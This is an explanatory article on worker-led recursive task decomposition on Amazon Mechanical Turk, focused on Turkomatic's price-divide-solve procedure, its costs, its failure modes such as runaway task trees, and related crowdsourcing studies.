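# Worker-led recursive task decomposition in crowdsourcing

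## Paid microtasks and the question of who splits the work

Crowdsourcing is the practice of giving work to a large, open group of people over the internet. Some of this work is done by volunteers, as on Wikipedia. Paid crowdsourcing usually runs through an online market, where strangers do small tasks for a few cents each. The person paying normally decides how to divide a large job into these tasks. Worker-led recursive task decomposition lets the workers decide instead. A worker who gets a task that looks too large writes a list of smaller tasks, called a decomposition or split. Other workers get those tasks and either do them or, if they are still too large, split them again. Workers then merge the answers to the smaller tasks into an answer to the task above them, and repeat this until one result is left. The main example is Turkomatic, a research system from 2011 and 2012 that ran on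 Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Whether worker-led decomposition works matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Some of them hope to answer and check questions too hard for any one person by splitting those questions into smaller ones. This approach, called factored cognition, requires someone to write the smaller questions so that a stranger who has not seen the rest can answer them usefully.

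### Amazon Mechanical Turk around 2010

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. Requesters, who could be people or firms, posted tasks and paid for them. Workers browsed the list and chose which tasks to do. Amazon called each task a human intelligence task, or HIT. A typical HIT was easy for people but hard for computers of the time, such as tagging a photo, transcribing a short piece of audio, or deciding whether a search result was relevant.

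A typical HIT took between a few seconds and a few minutes and paid one to ten cents. HITs of the same kind, such as one question asked about a thousand photos, were batched into groups. Researchers who scraped the descriptions of 13,449 groups in February 2010 found that the most common price was $0.03. *The Future of Crowd Work*, a 2013 review of the field by Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, cited reports that workers on the platform earned about $2 an hour on average, without benefits.

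Requesters and workers knew very little about each other. Krista Pawloski, who started on the platform in 2008 and later became an organiser for a workers' group, says in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon meant workers to stay anonymous, both to requesters and to one another. She adds that requesters used pseudonyms and could refuse to pay for finished work without consequences. Pawloski writes as an advocate, but Kittur and colleagues, several of whom had been requesters, made similar observations. They noted that a requester who broke a promise to pay faced few penalties, and that a worker who did a poor job could leave with less to lose than an employee, who needs references.

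Requesters with a large job therefore had to put everything a worker needed to know in the text of the HIT. They could limit a HIT to workers with a good record, but they could not easily train a particular person, talk a problem over, or count on the same worker coming back for the next step.

Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). It closed the service permanently on September 30, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

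### Workflows, and why they needed a programmer

A requester who wants labels for a thousand photographs can easily split the work into one HIT per photo, because no label depends on any other. Most work on the platform was like this. Proofreading an essay is harder to split. A requester could post a whole paragraph as a single HIT, but Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) showed in *Soylent* that the results could be poor. One worker, given a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected a spelling error by inserting a single character and left the rest alone. Another, asked to reword a phrase, inserted ten synonyms in a row, which made the sentence ungrammatical. As a rule of thumb, they estimated that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor.

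Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word, sent passages of a document to Mechanical Turk. It proofread them through a three-stage workflow, which is a set of small tasks linked so that the output of some becomes the input of others. In the Find stage, several workers each marked at least one phrase that needed attention, and the software kept any passage that at least 20% of them had marked. In the Fix stage, three to five workers rewrote a marked passage. They could read the whole paragraph but edit only that passage. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers voted on the rewrites, and nobody who had written one could vote. Workers earned six cents for finding, eight for fixing and four for verifying.

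Bernstein and colleagues tried this on five texts in which they had counted 49 errors. The workers caught 33 and fixed 29 of those, while Word's grammar checker caught 15. A paragraph cost $3.40 on average. The work took a median of just under three minutes, and the wait for workers took about 18. Workers proposed 62 different corrections, 28 of which were ungrammatical, so much of the final quality came from the voting. The researchers concluded that workers are much better at judging writing than at producing it. Systems in which workers write the splits handle bad ones the same way, by asking several people for the same thing and putting the answers to a vote.

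The team arrived at this division of the work after running dozens of experiments on Mechanical Turk over a year. Soylent alone involved 8,809 workers across 2,256 tasks. Among other things, they learned to separate finding errors from fixing them. A lazy worker who can choose which error to fix will choose the easiest, so the harder ones stay in the text. And if everyone edits the whole paragraph, the software cannot tell which edits were attempts at the same problem. These reasons have at least as much to do with how people behave at six cents a task as with proofreading, and a requester with a different kind of job could not assume that the same stages would work.

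Somebody then had to program the workflow, and *TurKit*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, explained why this put people off. The program posts a HIT (a paid microtask), waits for a person to do it, and uses the answer to write the next HIT. One answer may take hours, and a long run may take days. If the machine restarts or the program hits a bug halfway through, the requester loses answers already paid for, unless the programmer has written extra code to save the state of the run. The TurKit toolkit stored the result of every paid step in a database. After a crash, the program started again from its first line and read the stored answers instead of buying them again. This made workflows much easier to try out, but a requester still had to write one in JavaScript.

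### Divide-and-conquer and recursion

Divide-and-conquer is a standard programming method for problems too big to solve in one go. It breaks a problem into smaller ones, solves those, and combines the solutions. The method is recursive when it treats each smaller problem the same way as the original, which may mean splitting it again.

Suppose a family needs a list of everything in their house for an insurer. The whole house is too much for one person in one afternoon, so they split it by room. The bathroom is small enough for one person to list directly. The kitchen is still too much, so whoever has it splits it into cupboards and hands those out. They then combine the cupboard lists into a kitchen list, and the room lists into a list for the house. At every level the family follows the same rule. They do a task directly if it is small enough, and otherwise split it, apply the rule to each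 part, and merge the results. The house, its rooms and its cupboards form a task tree, with the original task at the top and the tasks that somebody does directly at the ends of the branches.

The rule is short because someone still has to judge whether a task is small enough and, if not, where to split it. These decisions are easier for a house than for an essay. A house is already divided into rooms, and the list for the bedroom doesn't depend on the plates in the kitchen, but what belongs in one paragraph of an essay depends on what is already in the others. A house also has a limited number of cupboards, whereas a person can nearly always think of another step to add to a written plan. Knowing when to stop matters because the number of tasks grows fast. If every task splits into four, three rounds produce 64 tasks at the lowest level, and a fourth produces 256.

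### Who makes the cuts

In the most common arrangement, the requester decides every split. Soylent worked this way, as did CastingWords, a transcription business on Mechanical Turk. CastingWords cut each recording into overlapping segments. One set of workers transcribed the segments, another checked the transcripts, and software then joined the text. The company could cut recordings by time alone, without understanding their content.

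A requester can use recursion and still decide how the work is split. Little and colleagues showed how to sort a list with quicksort, a textbook recursive method, using people for the comparisons. The program picks one item and asks workers whether each of the others belongs before or after it. It then does the same with each of the two shorter lists this produces, until nothing is left to sort. The workers' answers determine which list each item goes into, but workers never choose to make a split or think about what a sensible one would be.

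Some systems fix the sequence of stages but let workers decide how to split the work at one of them. In CrowdForge (2011), for example, a worker might write the outline of an article, and the software then posts the same follow-up HITs for every heading. The requester does not need to know the headings in advance, but has already decided that there will be an outline, when it is written, and what happens to each heading afterwards.

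In the worker-led arrangement, which Turkomatic uses, workers decide at every level whether and how to split the task. The requester describes the job in ordinary language. The software supplies the general rule (do the task or split it, then merge the results) and passes text from one worker to the next. It contains nothing specific to the job, whether that is writing an essay or planning a trip.

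Letting workers split the work spares a requester the year of experiments that went into Soylent and the need to write a program for each new kind of job. The requester may also sometimes be the wrong person to divide the work. Kittur and colleagues pointed out that one person may be unable to specify all the subtasks beforehand, and that the subtasks may change as the work goes on. For example, if a requester orders a guide to an unfamiliar city, only someone who has started reading about the city will know what sections the guide needs.

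The requester, however, knows what the job is for. A worker three levels down has only a line or two of text from another stranger, and little reason at these prices to puzzle over what it meant. Splitting is also an open-ended task, and Bernstein and colleagues put the share of poor results on such tasks at around 30%. Nobody had measured that rate for splits, but suppose it carried over, with one worker writing each split and nobody checking. If a job were split into four parts and each part were split once more, the chance that all five splits were sound would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about one in six. Voting should improve on this, but it requires paying several people for every step and cannot help when all the candidate splits are bad.

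Even people with a clear idea of what they want find it hard to write instructions for strangers. In another part of the Soylent study, ten students and administrative staff from a computer science department each saw an example of text before and after an edit, then wrote a request for workers to make the same kind of edit. One of the researchers wrote five more requests, and five workers attempted each of the fifteen. On average, 88% of the workers understood the request and made an honest attempt at it, and about 71% of the results were free of mistakes. Misunderstandings typically arose when a request had two requirements. For example, workers asked for a picture and proof that its licence allowed reuse found only the picture. The people writing these requests had seen an example of the result they wanted, and their requests were independent of each other, whereas a worker who splits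 a task must write several requests at once for a result nobody has seen, and the answers have to fit together.

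## How Turkomatic's price-divide-solve procedure works

A requester using Turkomatic typed the whole job into a single text box. Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented an early version in *Turkomatic* at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, in May 2011. Their 2012 paper, *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic*, describes a version that runs on a procedure they named price-divide-solve (PDS).

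### From the price question to the merge

In the first HIT of PDS, a worker judges whether somebody could do the task for 20 cents, but does not do the task. Twenty cents was a lot for one HIT in 2010, when the most common price was three cents. At the average wage of about $2 an hour, though, it paid for six minutes of work.

If the worker answers yes, the software posts the task itself for workers to answer, which is the solve step. If the worker answers no, the software posts a HIT asking workers to split the task into subtasks and mark them as serial or parallel. Workers do serial subtasks in order, because each uses an earlier result, and can do parallel subtasks at the same time. Every subtask then goes back to the price question, so workers may split it again. Once all the subtasks under a task have answers, a worker merges them into one answer, which goes up to the next level.

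The software can ask several workers to do the same solve, divide or merge step. The number it asks is the redundancy. Workers then vote, and only the winning answer or split goes forward. In plain form, the procedure looks like this:

```
PDS(task):
    ask a worker: can somebody do this task for 20 cents?

    if yes:
        ask one or more workers to do the task
        hold a vote and return the winning answer

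    if no:
        ask one or more workers to split the task
            and mark the subtasks as serial or parallel
        hold a vote and keep the winning split
        if parallel: run PDS on all the subtasks at once
        if serial:   run PDS on the subtasks one after another,
                     passing earlier answers along
        ask one or more workers to merge the answers
        hold a vote and return the winning merged answer
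```

PDS runs again on each subtask, and only the text of the task changes from one run to the next.

In one successful run, workers produced an essay about truth and lies. The task tree had seven tasks, including the essay itself. Workers split two of them and solved the other five directly. The tree below has the same counts, but its wording and layout are invented for illustration:

```
Write an essay on truth and lies
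    Write the introduction
    Write the body
        Argue that people should always tell the truth
        Argue that some lies are justified
        Compare the two arguments
    Write the conclusion
```

In this example, the first worker says that nobody could write the whole essay for 20 cents. Another worker splits it into an introduction, a body and a conclusion. The introduction and conclusion pass the price question, but the body does not, so a worker splits it into three passages, which all pass. After workers write the passages, one worker merges them into a body, and another merges the introduction, body and conclusion into the essay. The second merge can't start until the first has finished, so one slow passage delays both.

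The mark on a split also affects how long the job takes. If the three passages are marked parallel, the software posts them together and their waiting times overlap instead of adding up, as they would if marked serial. The difference could be large, since in Soylent workers spent only a few minutes on a paragraph but the software waited about 18 minutes for them to turn up. But a worker who has to compare two arguments before anyone has written them must guess their content. The worker who writes the split has to weigh the time saved against this risk without having done any of the tasks.

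### What workers saw

Turkomatic showed each worker the whole task tree as an indented list, with that worker's own task highlighted. Workers on an ordinary HIT saw only the text the requester had written for it, so a subtask like "Compare the two arguments" would have made no sense to them. In Turkomatic, a worker could see from the list that the arguments were about truth and lies, that the comparison belonged in the body of an essay, and that someone else would write the conclusion.

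The list let workers write short subtasks without repeating the background in each one, and gave them a chance to notice overlapping tasks. But it only showed what earlier workers had written. If the worker who split the body wanted the comparison to favour honesty but didn't write that, later workers could not know.

Reading the list also takes more time as the tree grows. A job that splits into four at every level has 85 entries after three rounds. A worker pricing one of the lowest tasks answers the same yes-or-no question as the first worker, but has to read far more to answer it well.

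Requesters could also watch the tree and edit it while workers were still working. If they make no edits, PDS continues with whatever wins each vote.

### What the essay would cost

The table estimates the cost of the truth-or-lies essay from its counts. Kulkarni and colleagues did not report this figure. The estimate uses $0.05 for each price or vote HIT and $0.20 for each of the others. It assumes that one worker prices each task and one votes after each solve, divide or merge step. It excludes Amazon's commission.

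| Step | Times in the tree | Price per HIT | Cost at redundancy 1 | Cost at redundancy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 7 | $0.05 | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| Divide | 2 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Solve | 5 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Merge | 2 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Vote | 9 | $0.05 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Total | | | $2.60 | $6.20 |

The total depends only on how many tasks workers split, not on which ones. With redundancy 3, a task that workers solve directly costs $0.70. A task that they split costs $1.35 plus the cost of its subtasks, because it needs both a split and a merge.

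About half of the $6.20 pays for writing the essay's parts. Splitting and merging cost $2.40, and pricing and voting cost $0.80. If the first worker had said yes to the whole essay, three workers would each have written a complete essay for 20 cents and a fourth would have picked one, for a total of $0.70. Splitting the job therefore costs the requester nearly nine times as much, which is worthwhile only if the result is much better.

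With redundancy 1, the voter sees only one candidate, so the vote is useless unless the voter can reject it. Without those nine votes, the essay would cost $2.15. With redundancy 3, some of the other assumptions matter more. If three workers answered each price question, the total would rise to $6.90, and three voters per step would raise it to $7.80.

The extra money spent at redundancy 3 reduces the risk of bad steps. At Bernstein and colleagues' rate of 30% poor results, nine solve, divide and merge steps with one worker each would all be sound only about 4% of the time. With three workers per step, at least one of the three results would be sound 97.3% of the time. If the voter always chose a sound result when there was one, all nine steps would be sound about 78% of the time.

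That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the voter makes no mistakes and that the three workers make theirs independently. The workers' mistakes often won't be independent. If a subtask is ambiguous, all three may misread it in the same way, and so may the voter, who reads the same words.

### No depth limit, no budget, one price

PDS is not guaranteed to end, unlike quicksort, whose lists keep getting shorter. Workers decide what the subtasks are, and nothing checks that they are smaller than the task being split. A worker who splits "write the introduction" might list "research the history of lying", a bigger job than the introduction itself. PDS also has no depth limit, a level below which workers must solve a task instead of splitting it again.

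The size of the tree is sensitive to the answers workers give. Suppose that every split produces four subtasks and that workers are equally likely to judge a task too large at every level. If that probability is 20%, the tree has five tasks on average. At 24%, it has 25. Above 25%, each split leads to more than one further split on average, and some trees never end. At 30%, about 12% of trees never end. Real tasks should get smaller further down the tree, which would lower the probability, but that depends on workers splitting tasks well.

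Even trees that end can be expensive. At the rates in the table, with redundancy 3, a job in which every task splits into four in each of three rounds costs about $73, and a fourth round raises that to about $294. PDS has no overall budget to stop it from posting more HITs, so a requester does not know in advance how large the bill will be.

Costs can become hard to control even when a programmer has fixed the stages in advance. Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues pointed this out about Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify workflow in *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows under Budget Constraints* (2015). Each error a worker finds leads to several possible corrections, and each correction needs several checks. Soylent limited this only with rules of thumb, such as its 20% cut-off for marked passages.

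The Budgeteer algorithm starts from a fixed sum for the whole text. It first asks three workers to find the error in each sentence. If all three point to the same place, it asks for three corrections, and if those agree, for three checks. It then spends nothing more on the easiest sentences and divides the remaining money among the others, giving more to those where workers disagreed about where the error was or how to fix it. For each sentence, it chooses how many workers to ask at each stage to minimize an upper bound on the chance of a wrong correction. In tests on Mechanical Turk, Budgeteer was about as accurate as earlier methods and cost 45% less on average.

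Budgeteer can do this because the number of sentences is known at the start and each goes through the same three stages. In PDS, the number of tasks and levels isn't known in advance. To keep to a $10 budget, it would have to divide the money among the first few subtasks before anyone had judged whether they needed splitting. The worker who wrote the split could perhaps suggest each subtask's share, but that would add another difficult judgment to a 20-cent HIT.

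The fixed price can also make a task more expensive. Suppose a worker thinks a task is worth 30 cents and answers the price question honestly by saying no. PDS then splits the task, because it cannot offer more money. Even if the split has only two parts and workers solve both directly, the total at redundancy 1 is $1.15. Paying one worker 30 cents to do the whole task would have cost $0.40, including the same price question and vote.

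A worker may also say no because the task is unclear or unpleasant rather than too large. Splitting an unclear task gives the next workers several unclear tasks. A subtask that asks only for a title pays 20 cents, the same as one that asks for a long paragraph. Workers choose their own HITs, so they have a reason to choose the title over the paragraph.

### The ten-minute question in the 2011 version

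A 2011 workshop version of Turkomatic limited tasks by time instead of money. Workers judged whether the task would fit into ten minutes and split it if it would not. One worker accepted or rejected each result, with no vote among several results.

At $2 an hour, ten minutes of work costs 33 cents, so the two versions separate small tasks from large ones at roughly the same point. Time may be easier to estimate, since a worker only has to imagine doing the task. But workers may still turn down a task that takes ten minutes or less if the price is too low. The 2012 question addresses this because it is about the price itself, although a worker who answers yes does not have to take the task.

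Neither question sets a standard of quality. A worker who counts a few careless sentences as an essay will answer that one can be written in ten minutes, or for 20 cents, but a worker who pictures a careful essay will answer no. The shape of the tree therefore depends partly on who picks up the first HIT.

The two ways of checking results have different weaknesses. A plain vote always produces a winner, even when all the candidates are bad, while a worker who can reject results can stop a bad one without having a better one to replace it. But the 2011 version relied on one person's judgment of a single result, with no second attempt to compare it to, so one careless worker who accepted everything would remove the check completely.

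To compare the methods, suppose again that 30% of results are poor, and that the checker is right four times out of five. Out of 100 results, the checker accepts 56 of the 70 good ones and 6 of the 30 poor ones, so about 90% of the accepted results are good. If the software orders a new result after each rejection and the requester pays for every attempt, an accepted result costs about 40 cents at the 2012 rates. Three results and a vote cost 65 cents. The vote gives a good result up to 97% of the time, but less often if voters make mistakes. Voting therefore costs more for a fairly small improvement on each step, though the improvements add up over the nine steps of the essay.

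### Are serial or parallel splits better?

In PDS, the worker who writes the split chooses between serial and parallel subtasks. In *Efficient Task Decomposition in Crowdsourcing* (2014), Jiang and Matsubara used a mathematical model to study whether serial splits, which they call vertical, or parallel splits, which they call horizontal, give better results.

Jiang and Matsubara use the example of proofreading a three-paragraph article. In a parallel split, three workers each do all the proofreading for one paragraph. In a serial split, each worker does one of Soylent's three stages for the whole article, starting from the previous worker's output. The model assumes that good early work makes later work easier, and they cite the 2012 Turkomatic paper for this idea.

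The model has as many workers as subtasks. Each worker *i* chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs the worker *e*². Each subtask has a difficulty *w*, and the difficulties add up to 1. The simulations give the quality *q* of the subtasks in a serial split as

q₁ = e₁^w₁

q₂ = e₁^w₁ × e₂^w₂

and so on, with one more factor for each subtask. The quality of the whole job is the sum of these. Early effort therefore counts several times. Take two equally difficult subtasks, so that both exponents are 0.5, and let both workers put in an effort of 0.64. The qualities are 0.8 and 0.64, and the total is 1.44. If the second worker's effort drops to 0.16, the total falls to 1.12. If the first worker's effort drops to 0.16 instead, it falls to 0.72.

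Workers in the model care only about their pay minus the cost of their effort. Jiang and Matsubara tried two ways of paying them. In one, workers equally share a reward that depends on the quality of the whole job. In the other, each worker's pay depends on how much their effort adds to the total. Under equal shares, workers put more effort into easy subtasks than hard ones. Pay by contribution gives them more reason to work on the hard ones, though they still put at least as much effort into the easy ones.

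The simulations for two subtasks covered all nine ways to divide the difficulty in steps of 0.1. Serial splits generally gave higher quality than parallel ones under both payment schemes, and simulations with three to nine subtasks gave similar results. When workers shared the payment equally, serial splits worked better if they began with a fairly hard subtask, so difficulties of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 beat 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. When workers were paid by contribution and the first subtask had a difficulty of 0.5, the best arrangement put 0.4 next and 0.1 last.

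The advantage of serial splits depends heavily on how the model treats parallel work, because it divides each parallel worker's effort among all the stages in proportion to their difficulty. With three equally hard stages, a parallel proofreader working at full effort can put only a third of it into finding errors, while the error-finder in a serial split can put in all of it. But the parallel proofreader has one paragraph to read and the error-finder has three, so a third of the effort should be about as effective. The quality formula does not adjust effort for this difference in workload.

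The model also leaves out the tradeoff between speed and coherence. Serial work takes longer because each worker has to wait for the previous one to finish, but parallel workers may produce parts that do not fit together, such as two essay paragraphs that make the same point.

The model's payment schemes don't match Turkomatic's either. PDS pays a flat 20 cents for a subtask, regardless of how good the finished essay is. If the model's workers were guaranteed a flat fee, their best choice would be to make no effort, since they find effort unpleasant and it wouldn't raise their pay. In practice, a worker may fear rejection or want to do the job properly, but the model includes neither motive.

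Jiang and Matsubara acknowledge that splitting a task creates worse incentives than giving all of it to one worker, but they split tasks because it may be hard to find a worker with enough time for the whole task. PDS starts from much the same consideration, since its first question is whether somebody would do the task for 20 cents.

Later data on software projects do not test the model, though they can appear to. Khanfor (2023), in *Tasks Decomposition Approaches in Crowdsourcing Software Development*, summarises both Turkomatic and the model, then examines projects on TopCoder, a marketplace where programmers compete to complete software tasks. The task failure rate was above the platform's average of 15.7% in a project Khanfor labels vertical and below it in one he labels horizontal.

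However, Khanfor uses the two words as software developers do. A vertical task runs through every layer of a program, from what the user sees to the server behind it, while a horizontal task covers one layer. A programmer who builds one feature through all the layers is closer to Jiang and Matsubara's parallel proofreader, who does every stage for one paragraph, so the two papers use the labels in nearly opposite ways. The comparison would be weak evidence in any case, because it includes only one project of each kind.

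In the model, every split is already sound, meaning that the subtasks cover the whole job without overlapping and each worker understands what to do. The model therefore doesn't address who should write the split. Its advice applies to a requester who knows how difficult each part is and can choose the order. A worker who splits a task in PDS must first find the parts and guess which ones depend on each other. If that worker leaves out the comparison between the two arguments, the essay will lack one whether the remaining subtasks are done serially or in parallel.

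## What happened when the crowd planned alone

Most jobs failed when workers planned them without supervision. For the 2012 study, Kulkarni and colleagues gave Turkomatic more than twenty kinds of request and left the splitting, solving and merging to whoever picked up the HITs. They also ran jobs in which requesters could step in, and those went better. Workers had 20 minutes to finish a HIT after accepting it, and the software reposted any HIT still open after five days. Some tasks ran with a redundancy of one to three.

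Kulkarni and colleagues write that most of the unsupervised runs failed but don't give the overall failure rate, which could be 55% or 95%. Their table lists the outcomes of five runs, too few to estimate the rate from, especially if the researchers picked them to show the different ways a run can go.

In the 2011 version, workers attempted three jobs on their own and completed none. This is weak evidence by itself, because all three would fail one time in eight even if half of all such jobs succeeded. But workers also struggled with the other version, which set different limits on task size and checked results differently.

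### Trees with 1, 5, 7, 17 and 55 subtasks

The five runs in the table had 7, 17, 1, 55 and 5 subtasks, counting the original job as one. The run with seven produced the essay on truth and lies. The estimates below give the cost of finishing trees of these sizes, using the prices and assumptions from the earlier estimate for that essay. Most of the costs are ranges because they depend on how many tasks workers split.

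| Subtasks in the tree | Cost at redundancy 1 | Cost at redundancy 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| 5 | $1.75 to $2.00 | $4.15 to $4.80 |
| 7 (the essay) | $2.60 | $6.20 |
| 17 | $5.35 to $7.10 | $12.55 to $17.10 |
| 55 | $16.75 to $23.25 | $39.15 to $56.05 |

A requester who typed a sentence or two into the text box could therefore end up with a bill of 30 cents or of more than $50.

A tree has only one subtask when the first worker quickly decides that somebody could do the whole job for 20 cents, so nobody splits it. That decision may be correct, since some jobs are small, but PDS gives the worker no reason to think hard about it. Workers earn the same whether they answer yes or no to the price question, and the worker who answers does not have to do the task. After one careless yes, Turkomatic posts the whole job as an ordinary HIT, offering 20 cents for what may be hours of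 work.

The road trip went wrong in the opposite way. Listing landmarks is a sensible early step in planning a trip, but the workers kept rebuilding the list instead of using it in later steps. The software could not detect this cycle because it treats each subtask as new text and cannot match two requests for the same list if they are worded differently. Workers could see the whole tree and might have noticed, but PDS only lets them price, solve, split, merge or vote. None of these actions closes a subtask that another branch already covers.

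Another request was for department chairs, the professors who head university departments, but workers responded with chairs from IKEA. A short subtask can easily cause this kind of mistake, because somebody who reads only "List the chairs" may well think of furniture. Turkomatic's indented list showed each worker the original request, which should have settled the meaning, but it could only help workers who read it. Such mistakes also tend to grow, because once a subtask mentions a furniture shop, a later worker who follows the instructions carefully will take the job further in the wrong direction.

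Kulkarni and colleagues use the word *derailment* for runs that go off course, but its meaning shifts between their two papers. If it means endless splitting, it does not fit the run that had only five subtasks. Workers can also lose sight of the original goal while the tree is still small, and it makes sense to count that as derailment too, since in both cases more work from the crowd brings the job no closer to what the requester wanted. The two problems need different remedies, because a limit on depth or spending would stop an endless tree but would not help when workers in a small tree are looking for the wrong kind of chair.

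### Splits that only work for one person

Many of the bad splits would have been reasonable as a to-do list for one person. For example, one subtask for writing an essay was to "acquire a writing utensil or a computer". But PDS passes only text between workers, so one worker finding a pen doesn't help another write the introduction. Everyone on Mechanical Turk already had a computer, so the only possible answer was a line like "I have a computer". At redundancy 3, the requester would pay three people to write that line and a fourth to choose the best version.

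Other splits gave different workers steps that the same person has to do in sequence, such as thinking about the topic and then writing the thoughts down. If the first worker just submits "done", the second has to start from nothing, but if the first writes the thoughts down, the second has little left to do except copy them. Marking the subtasks as serial does not help. A serial split works when the first step produces something the next worker can use, such as a list of arguments or a table of hotel prices.

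Some subtasks restated the task above them. For example, a worker given "Write an essay on truth and lies" might list "Write about truth and lies" as one of the steps. The next worker then answers the price question for the restated task, and if they judge it as the first worker did, they also answer no. The requester has paid for a split and will have to pay for a merge, but the job is no smaller.

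None of this matters much on a personal to-do list, because the same person does every step, remembers what the earlier ones were for, and can skip a step that turns out to be pointless. People write such lists all the time, but few ever have to write instructions for a group of strangers who cannot ask questions.

The best workers on Turkomatic wrote self-contained instructions, which a stranger could follow without knowing what the writer had in mind. An invented example for the essay is: "Write a paragraph of about 100 words arguing that some lies are justified. Give one example from everyday life. Do not discuss arguments for honesty, because another worker is writing about those." From this, the next worker knows what to produce, how long it should be and what to leave out. "Write the body" specifies none of these, but it takes far less time to write and earns the worker the same 20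 cents.

Low pay is probably not the whole explanation, because workers on the same platform put real effort into tasks that paid much less. In 2010, Little, Chilton and colleagues paid workers two cents to write or improve a factual description of a photograph, in experiments reported in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*. The workers spent an average of 211 seconds on it, which comes to about 34 cents an hour. They could see the photograph and knew what a description was, whereas Turkomatic's workers had to imagine a finished essay or trip plan, work out its parts and decide what somebody else would need to be told.

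### How early workers influenced later ones

A strong worker early in a run helped the workers who came later. One likely reason is that later workers could use the clear, complete instructions already in the indented list as examples when writing their own.

Little and colleagues saw this kind of influence when they asked workers to invent names for six made-up companies. In one version, each worker saw all earlier suggestions, while in the other, everyone worked alone. When workers could see earlier suggestions, the first worker's five names for an online chat company all contained the word "chat", and so did all five names from each of the next two workers. Only three of the fifteen corresponding names from people working alone used the word. Names from workers who could see earlier suggestions were rated slightly higher on average, at 6.4 out of 10 against 6.2, but the best name for four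 of the six companies came from somebody working alone.

Early mistakes can spread in the same way. In another experiment, sixteen workers took turns trying to read a blurred passage, each starting from the previous workers' guesses. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." By the eighth worker, the group had misread it as an invitation to ask for anything the reader needed. This reading made some sense, so later workers filled in the gaps to match, and after sixteen workers only 30% of the words were right. Several people who saw the same passage without anyone else's guesses read nearly all of it correctly.

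A bad split in Turkomatic was even harder to undo. Once a split has won its vote in PDS, the workers below it can price, solve or split its parts, but they cannot replace the split itself. The workers reading blurred text could change an earlier guess, though they seldom did, and in the photograph experiment 17% of the changes to a description ignored the existing text and started again.

Little and colleagues suggest running several chains of workers side by side at first, then continuing only the best one. In Turkomatic, this would mean growing two or three trees for a couple of levels before choosing one. Voters could then see what each split led to instead of predicting it. The requester would pay for some unused work, but only near the top of the tree, where there are few tasks and a bad split does the most damage.

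### Why more voters did not help

More redundancy did not solve the problem of bad splits. If three workers all write a to-do list meant for one person, voters can only choose among those lists. Even when one of the three is better, voters may find it hard to tell. In Soylent, voters can read a corrected sentence and see whether it is grammatical, but the faults in a split may only show up later, when strangers try to do the subtasks or somebody has to merge the answers.

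Voting can miss a good answer even when the question has a definite one. In the blurred-text experiment, sixteen people working alone guessed at each passage, and the software chose the most common guess for each word. It got 62% of the words right. Choosing the right guess whenever any worker had made one would have raised this to 76%. So for about one word in seven, at least one worker guessed correctly but the vote chose a different guess. Accuracy levelled off after about eight workers.

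Turkomatic's voters were also biased toward more detailed splits. A longer list looks more careful, and a voter with a minute to compare three lists can tell which is longest much faster than which would work.

Longer photograph descriptions also got higher ratings, and length accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings. When workers improved each other's descriptions, the final versions averaged 336 characters and a rating of 7.9 out of 10. When they worked alone and others voted for the best, the winners averaged 241 characters and 7.4. Little and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between the two methods after adjusting for length. Length is a fairly good sign of quality in a factual description, because a longer text can hold more facts. But when workers split a task, each extra line adds a task that the requester has to pay for and a result that someone has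 to merge later.

If voters share a bias, adding more of them can make the result worse. Suppose that a short split is better than a long one, but each voter has only a 40% chance of choosing it. A majority vote of three people then picks the short split about 35% of the time, and a majority vote of five picks it about 32% of the time. If each voter had a 60% chance instead, a majority vote of three would pick it about 65% of the time. The requester pays for the extra votes in both cases and cannot tell from the result whether they helped. CrowdForge avoided a vote by having workers merge several outlines.

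### How a task tree runs away

A simple calculation, which Kulkarni and colleagues did not make, illustrates how a preference for longer splits could stop a tree from ever finishing. Suppose that workers split each task into *b* parts with probability *q*, and that *b* and *q* are the same throughout the tree. Each task then leads to *bq* new tasks on average, so the second level of the tree averages *bq* tasks, the third (*bq*)², and so on.

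Mathematicians call this a branching process. According to Durham University's lecture notes, the idea came from a question about how many children people must have on average for a family name to survive. With fewer than one child per person, each generation is smaller than the last and the name dies out. Similarly, a task tree is certain to end if *bq* is at most 1, and has some chance of going on forever if *bq* is greater than 1.

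When *bq* is below 1, the average number of tasks in the tree is

1 / (1 − *bq*)

With three parts per split and a 30% chance of splitting, *bq* is 0.9 and the average tree has 10 tasks. But few trees are close to that average. 70% of the time, the first worker says yes and the tree has a single task. If the first worker says no, each of the three subtasks starts a tree that itself averages 10 tasks, so the whole tree averages 31. At redundancy 3 and the prices in the table, the requester would pay 70 cents for most jobs and an average of about $28 for the rest.

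At exactly *bq* = 1, which means splitting a third of the tasks if each split makes three parts, every tree still ends. However, the average size is infinite because rare, enormous trees outweigh all the small ones. A requester's running average of the bills would keep climbing as more jobs came in.

In the earlier example, with four parts per split and the same 30% chance of splitting, *bq* is 1.2 and about 12% of trees never end. To see where the 12% comes from, let *s* be the probability that a tree ends. It can end in two ways. Either the first worker says yes, which happens 70% of the time, or the first worker says no and all four of the smaller trees end. This gives

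*s* = 0.7 + 0.3*s*⁴

The right solution is the smallest positive one, *s* ≈ 0.88, rather than *s* = 1, so about 12% of trees never end. The share is this low only because most trees stop at the first price question. Of the trees that workers split at least once, about 40% never end.

Paying more workers to write splits and letting voters choose the most detailed one can produce trees that never end, even if the workers are no worse than before. Suppose that three quarters of the splits workers write have three parts and one quarter have four. If one worker writes each split, the average is 3.25 parts. With a 30% chance of splitting, *bq* is 0.975, so every tree ends and the average size is 40 tasks. If three workers each write a split and voters always choose the longest, a four-part split wins whenever at least one of the three has four parts, which is about 58% of the time. The average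 rises to 3.58 parts and *bq* to 1.07, and about 5% of trees never end.

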